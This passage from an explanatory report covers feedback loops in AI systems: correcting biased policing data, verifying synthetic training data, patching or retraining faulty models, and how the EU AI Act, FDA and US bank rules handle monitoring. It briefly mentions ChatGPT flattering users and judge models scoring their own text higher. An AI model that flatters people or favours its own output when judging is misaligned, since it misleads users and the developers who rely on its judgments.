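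The correction applies only to crimes that officers discover. Residents' reports don't depend on where police patrol, so the software has to count them in full, including those from districts that officers did not visit that day.

Ensign and colleagues tested this in simulations of the two Oakland districts with the most drug records. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first district. With the correction, that district's share in their urn model moved close to that level instead of rising to 100%. A police department could use the method without access to the software's code, because it changes only the input data.

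The correction stops new records from adding to the bias but does not repair the old ones. In the urn simulations, each old record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, so about half were gone after 69 days. A department that never discards records would have to wait much longer for the bias to fade.

The method also assumes that patrols discover crime at a rate that matches the true crime rate. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but officers search people more often in A, so a patrol there is twice as likely to discover an offence. The corrected record would then show twice as much crime in A. If police never visit B, the rule discards every discovery in A and the software learns nothing. Ensign and colleagues accept that the correction might fail if the records do not follow true crime rates, and they did not test it in a working police department.

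### Checking synthetic data before reuse

Synthetic data need a different repair because the examples themselves may be wrong. Developers can check each example with a verifier and keep only those that pass. The verifier may be a person, an automatic test such as running code, or a stronger model.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed how much a verifier can help. A model trained on 200,000 examples of a matrix calculation got 20% of new problems right to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was right for 60% of problems, but the candidate it rated most likely was right for only 19%, so the model often produced a correct answer without ranking it first.

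New models trained on its unchecked answers did worse than the original, even with 10 million examples. When a program that knew the correct answers removed the wrong ones, accuracy nearly doubled. A verifier does not have to be perfect, though. For questions with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that training succeeds as long as the original model's error rate is below

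1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

where φ is the share of correct answers that the verifier keeps and ψ is the share of wrong ones. If it keeps all the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, the limit is 80%. Below that limit, most of the answers that pass are correct. Above it, most are wrong, and the new model learns the wrong answers.

A stronger model is not always a better verifier. In a second experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries and the more capable Llama-3 chose which to keep for training, but its choices worked about as well as random ones. Llama-2's own choices gave better results, perhaps because it favoured summaries that were easy to learn from. The best method was to keep the summaries closest to human-written ones. Training on the closest eighth beat training on the full set of human summaries. But this method required a human summary of every article, so it could not have replaced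 the human work.

#### When the verifier is biased

Repeated checking makes a model more like its verifier. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved this for linear regression. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, but the verifier favours answers near 10.5. If each round of training halves the model's distance from 10.5, the model's answers will approach 10.5 instead of the true value.

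| Round | Model that starts at 12 | Its error | Model that starts at 10.2 | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 2.00 | 10.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 10.69 | 0.69 | 10.46 | 0.46 |
| Long run | 10.50 | 0.50 | 10.50 | 0.50 |

The verifier improves the poor model and harms the good one. The pass rate keeps rising in both cases, so a team that watched only that number would see steady progress. This is a new feedback loop, in which the model picks up the verifier's bias and its output then seems to confirm that the verifier is right. A stricter verifier with the same bias only moves the model to 10.5 sooner.

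Yi and colleagues also tested an image generator trained on 500 pictures of handwritten digits. For 40 rounds, a verifier picked the most realistic tenth of the generator's output for the next round of training. The generator reached 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on 60,000 real pictures. Without a verifier, quality fell severely. The best verifier had been trained on the 60,000 real pictures, so much of the improvement came indirectly from real data. Verifiers trained on fewer pictures brought smaller gains, and some eventually made the generator worse.

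Language models that judge text have a bias of this kind. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that a strong judge can agree with people about 80% of the time but gives higher scores to text it recognises as its own. The survey describes this bias as especially hard to remove, because the judge favours text that is predictable to it, and training leads a model to write such text. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which political bias grew over repeated rounds of training even though the researchers had prevented model collapse.

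Models' bias towards their own work depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on revising text to meet instructions that a program could check, and found that the models showed little or no preference for their own work. Developers should therefore use automatic tests where they can, and have people check a sample of what a judge model accepts and rejects.

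#### Five rounds of instruction tuning

A verifier can ensure that the answers in synthetic training data are correct even when the questions are unsuitable for training. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five small models wrote new training questions over five rounds, and an outside model, GPT-5-mini, checked the answers. Each round restarted from the same base model and trained it on all the data so far, including the original human data.

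When models wrote their own training questions in the ordinary way, they practised what they were already good at. After such training, Llama-3-8B improved at problems about money but got worse at algebra, which was already a weakness. Luo and colleagues therefore developed KITE, which identifies a model's weak skills, has the model write questions about them, and keeps those on which its plausible answers disagree moderately. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Self-Instruct is a common method in which a model writes new tasks based on a few examples.

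| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct | With KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

Adding Self-Instruct questions gave worse results than using the human data alone, even though the same verifier had checked the answers. KITE did better than the human data alone by 0.7 to 1 percentage point. In a longer test with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy kept rising for nine rounds, but the gains shrank. GPT-5-mini's corrections added its knowledge to the data, so the models did not achieve this alone.

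Making the check too strict can also increase a model's error. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a verifier that measures errors perfectly. When training updated only some of a model's parameters, as developers often do to save money, tightening the check at first reduced the model's error, then increased it because too few examples passed. A strict check may also pass mainly examples that the model already handles well, which do little to improve it. Like the proof by Yi and colleagues, this analysis concerns linear regression, so it doesn't give developers an exact threshold for a chatbot.

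### Patch, roll back or retrain?

After repairing the data, a team still has to deal with models that learned from the faulty version. Filtering and unlearning often leave part of the problem behind, so the main choices are these:

| Repair | Speed and cost | What it fixes | What it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, such as a new instruction | Hours, very cheap | Behaviour in the situations it covers | The learned habit and the faulty data | Deployed: ChatGPT, Codex, Grok |
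| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o, cheap, but loses the update's improvements | Everything the update changed in the model | Older faults, the faulty data and the reward | Deployed: ChatGPT |
| Retraining from a clean snapshot | Days to months, expensive for large models | Everything the model learned after the snapshot | Any errors still in the data | Laboratory experiments |

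A clean snapshot is a copy of the model saved before the error. Rollback puts an old version back into use, whereas retraining starts from the snapshot and adds the later improvements again with repaired data. A team can apply a patch on the first night, roll back the next day and release a retrained model later.

A rollback removes a fault only if the earlier version didn't have it. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 would have reduced the goblin mentions but not eliminated them, because GPT-5.4 produced them too. A rollback also cannot reverse what users came to believe or remove the answers they posted online.

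*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides the best evidence for restarting from a snapshot. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave small models traits such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them to prefer the previous version's answers to the original model's. When each round continued from the latest model, the superstition usually persisted or grew, in some runs until it was extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, traits did not grow, with one exception, where growth stopped after the second round.

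Restarting does not remove a trait that is still in the data. In a related experiment, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned the original model in each round on the previous version's answers. With enough examples, a mystical, emotional style of writing lasted for at least 20 rounds without getting stronger. When they trained models on documents instead of answers, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. The loop gain in those conditions seems to be about 1 or lower, so restarting can stop an error from growing, but removing the error also requires cleaning the data.

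These experiments used artificial traits and far less data than commercial training. They also assumed that users always prefer the newest version's answers, but real users may stop preferring them once a trait becomes irritating.

### What to keep before trouble starts

Every repair relies on something the team saved earlier. The team can't restore a model version it has deleted, or retrain on last year's data after overwriting it. To reweight the data, the team needs the probability that each item would be shown, which the system has to record when it chooses what to show.

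Human data is especially hard to replace because some old web pages disappear and about a third of new ones contain AI-written text. Xie and Hu recommend that developers keep a permanent set of human data to use in every training round, and log how they generated each batch of synthetic data. Adding new data to the old data, instead of replacing it, also limits model collapse. The reference set has to stay separate from this human training data, because a model trained on the reference set could pass the test without being repaired.

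Xie and Hu also suggest limits on the synthetic share of training data: 60% to 90% for creative work, 30% to 50% for chatbots that follow instructions, and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. These limits are rules of thumb, not measured thresholds. A biased verifier may make an otherwise safe share harmful.

### Testing whether the error regrows

A single good result after a repair doesn't show that the loop is broken. Suppose a photo-tagging company finds that its model labels 77% of ambiguous photos "nurse" when the true share is 67%, and a repair cuts the excess from 10 percentage points to 1. If the excess is 1.3 points after the next update and 1.7 after the one following, the error is growing by about 30% per update and at that rate will pass 10 points at the ninth update after the repair. If the excess is instead 0.8 and then 0.6 points, the error is shrinking.

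Such small differences are hard to measure. To distinguish an excess of 1 point from 1.3, the company would need to check nearly 400,000 ambiguous photos per update. It could instead plant a larger error in a test copy that no customer uses, much as Roe and colleagues planted traits in their models. If the planted excess grows by the same 30%, from 20 points to 26, the company would need to check only about 400 photos per update. This assumes that large and small errors grow at the same rate, which the company could check by planting errors of several sizes.

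The test should cover several rounds, because a biased verifier can produce early gains that later reverse. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing only if it was well above its starting level in the fourth round or later. OpenAI's account of the goblins includes no comparable test and no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair.

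## What do laws and standards require?

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to guard against feedback loops, but that duty will not apply before December 2027. US rules for medical devices and guidance for banks cover monitoring and updates more generally. All three leave companies to choose most of the measurements.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in its fourth paragraph, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must design them to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs. If such a feedback loop still arises, providers must take suitable measures against it.

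Only some systems count as high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank analysis from a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes two ways a system can qualify. It can be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Or it can have one of the listed purposes in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness would normally qualify. A music recommender or a general chatbot usually would not, so this duty would not have covered ChatGPT's flattery or its goblins.

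The rule applies only if the system also keeps learning in use. The Act's articles don't define this, but *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction on the European Commission's website, defines it as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A hiring tool that adjusts its ranking whenever a recruiter clicks on a candidate fits that description. A lending model that stays fixed until staff train, test and release a new version apparently does not, even though its feedback loop can be just as strong. Most of the loops described so far run through this kind of offline retraining. It is less clear how the wording applies to software that retrains and replaces a model every night without anyone's approval.

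*Article 10*, on the European Commission's website, partly fills this gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This applies whether or not the system learns in use, so it could cover a bank's annual retraining and test data that have filled up with the system's own labels. Providers must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them. A lender with no repayment records for taxi drivers would have such a gap, but Article 10 does not require it to lend to a random sample of them.

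Neither article sets a limit on how strong a feedback loop may be. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and interprets its robustness requirement as resilience against disruptions to performance. Some loops cause no visible disruption because the system's predictions keep matching its records.

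Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has allowed providers of systems that are not high-risk to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. It again singles out cases where outputs influence later inputs, but it doesn't require these providers to look for bias. Providers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. That could make it difficult to check several updates later whether the bias has returned, unless they can argue that the correction isn't complete until it has passed that check.

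### Monitoring under Article 72

Articles 10 and 15 mostly concern how providers build a system, while *Article 72*, on the European Commission's website, covers what they do afterwards. Providers of high-risk systems have to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and use them to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on feedback loops. They have to follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. According to *Recital 155*, on the European Commission's website, monitoring is key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that keep learning.

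The provider may depend on its customers for the data. If police use the system, the duty does not cover their sensitive operational data. This means data about preventing, detecting or prosecuting crime, where disclosing the data could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A provider might therefore be unable to see some of the records it needs to detect a feedback loop in policing.

Where relevant, Article 72 also requires an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is the closest the Act comes to addressing the hidden loops that Google's engineers described. CERRE gives a hypothetical example of a hospital with four systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third's output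 to help allocate beds. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on data from newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The same score now means something different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

This example is a chain of errors, and it becomes a loop only if the later decisions affect the records the first vendor uses for retraining. Even so, it shows how each vendor could follow its own plan while the combined system gets worse.

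#### When a change needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a later change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes through continued learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and assessed them.

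Whether those limits stop a slow feedback loop depends on how the provider writes them. Suppose a plan lets the gap in error rates between two groups grow by one percentage point per update. After ten updates, the gap could be ten points wider without breaking the plan. If the plan instead capped the gap at one point above the originally assessed level, the second one-point increase would exceed the limit. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment, and asks for clearer guidance on where routine updates end. Its example is an employer that retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the model's performance across demographic groups.

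#### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 10 and 15, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The two articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products, such as medical devices.

The regulation did not postpone Article 72 itself. But the European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of answers to EU governments about the proposed delay, explains that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Duties elsewhere in the Act for high-risk systems only therefore have no practical effect before then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which leaves providers of hiring software three months to use it. The guidance will include a voluntary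 template, whereas the original Act called for a binding one.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation gives no test for whether retraining on new data counts as such a change, so an old lending model might stay exempt while its feedback loop continues. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

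### US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer may need a new review before making a significant change. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, listing the changes it plans to make. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

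The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices recommends that each plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Plans can cover both automatic and manual updates, so their use doesn't depend on the AI Act's distinction between learning in use and offline retraining.

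The manufacturer proposes the tests and the results an update must achieve, and the FDA reviews them. This is a chance to address a feedback loop before it forms. The plan for a sepsis alert, for example, could require the hospital to record which patients staff treated because of an alert, so that successful treatment doesn't make the warning signs look harmless in the data.

Medical device manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning of them. These reports are better suited to sudden failures than to slow feedback loops, because a gradual loss of accuracy may not produce any single event that someone attributes to the device.

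In 2021, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The last calls for monitoring models in use and for controls on the risks of retraining, including unintended bias. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, including which signals should trigger a response and how users' behaviour affects results. It said the request set no new expectations for manufacturers.

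### US banks

Banks used statistical models long before the current interest in AI, and their supervisors developed detailed guidance on them. The best known is the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in April 2011, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7. Supervisors can revise or withdraw such guidance without new legislation, so a bank has to check which version its supervisor currently applies. The 2011 text is still a useful comparison because it describes monitoring in more practical detail than the AI Act does.

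It asked banks to check regularly that a model was working as intended and to compare its forecasts with actual results, a comparison it called outcomes analysis. Because loans may take years to default, it also recommended early-warning measures soon after a model was introduced. Banks that adjusted a model were supposed to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes.

These checks can find a model that has become inaccurate, but they are less able to detect a feedback loop. Outcomes analysis would find no error at the bank whose interest rates cause half of its defaults. Comparing the old and new models doesn't help with rejected applicants, since neither model can be tested on loans the bank never made.

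The guidance recommended that banks track overrides, cases in which staff depart from the model's advice, and analyse how they turned out. This could incidentally fill some gaps in the data, because when a loan officer lends to someone the model would have rejected, the bank can observe the outcome. But officers choose these borrowers for a reason, so the resulting data can't replace a random sample.

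In the EU, lenders will also have to follow the AI Act when they provide high-risk credit software. Article 72 of the Act lets financial institutions add its monitoring requirements to the plans they already keep under financial law, as long as this gives equivalent protection.

### Technical standards

A law can state a general duty and leave the details to technical standards. Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but doesn't prescribe any. European standards bodies are preparing standards for high-risk systems at the Commission's request. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, though the Commission stresses that using the standards is voluntary. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* reports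 that the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 dealt with which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on what their providers must do was to come later.

The international standards in this area mostly specify processes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI systems, an organisation decides what to monitor and how, reviews the results and corrects failures. An auditor can certify that the organisation has such a process, but the certificate does not show that its systems are free of harmful feedback loops.

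The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to Article 15, recommends ISO/IEC TS 25058 for evaluating robustness and the ISO/IEC TR 24029 series for neural networks. A robustness test typically alters a network's inputs and checks whether its output stays acceptable. A test for a feedback loop has to follow the output back into later data, as the random-noise method for search engines does. None of these ISO/IEC documents sets a pass mark for a feedback-loop test. The NIST report on monitoring describes gaps in current practice and imposes no duties.

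### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who must monitor | What they must measure | Who sees the results | What triggers correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Performance and continued compliance, with no set measure for loops | Provider, and authorities through documentation and incident reports | Failure to meet the requirements |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer | Reportable harm and malfunctions, plus the tests in any authorised change plan | Manufacturer and FDA; the public can search many incident reports | A risk to patients; an update that fails its tests cannot go ahead under the plan |
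| US banks, 2011 guidance | Bank (expected, not legally required) | Forecasts against outcomes, overrides, comparisons with other models | Bank's managers and board, and its supervisors | Results outside limits that the bank sets |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | Whatever the organisation decides is necessary | Its managers and auditors | Failure to meet the standard or its own rules |

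Outsiders will learn little from most of this monitoring unless something goes badly wrong. Under the AI Act, providers will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them, according to the law firm CMS. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that these incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring loop that gradually excludes a group could qualify once it amounts to illegal discrimination, but someone would have to notice it first. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same 2027 and 2028 starting dates for the reporting duty.

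The AI Act's rules on feedback loops do not yet apply, so no authority has enforced them. There is also no well-known case of the FDA or a US bank supervisor penalising a company specifically over a feedback loop. The complaints about ChatGPT's false statements were made under data protection law and concern inaccurate personal data. After users or employees noticed the problems, OpenAI announced fixes for ChatGPT's flattery and its mentions of goblins, and xAI announced one for Grok's answers about its surname. Both companies presented the fixes as their own decisions.
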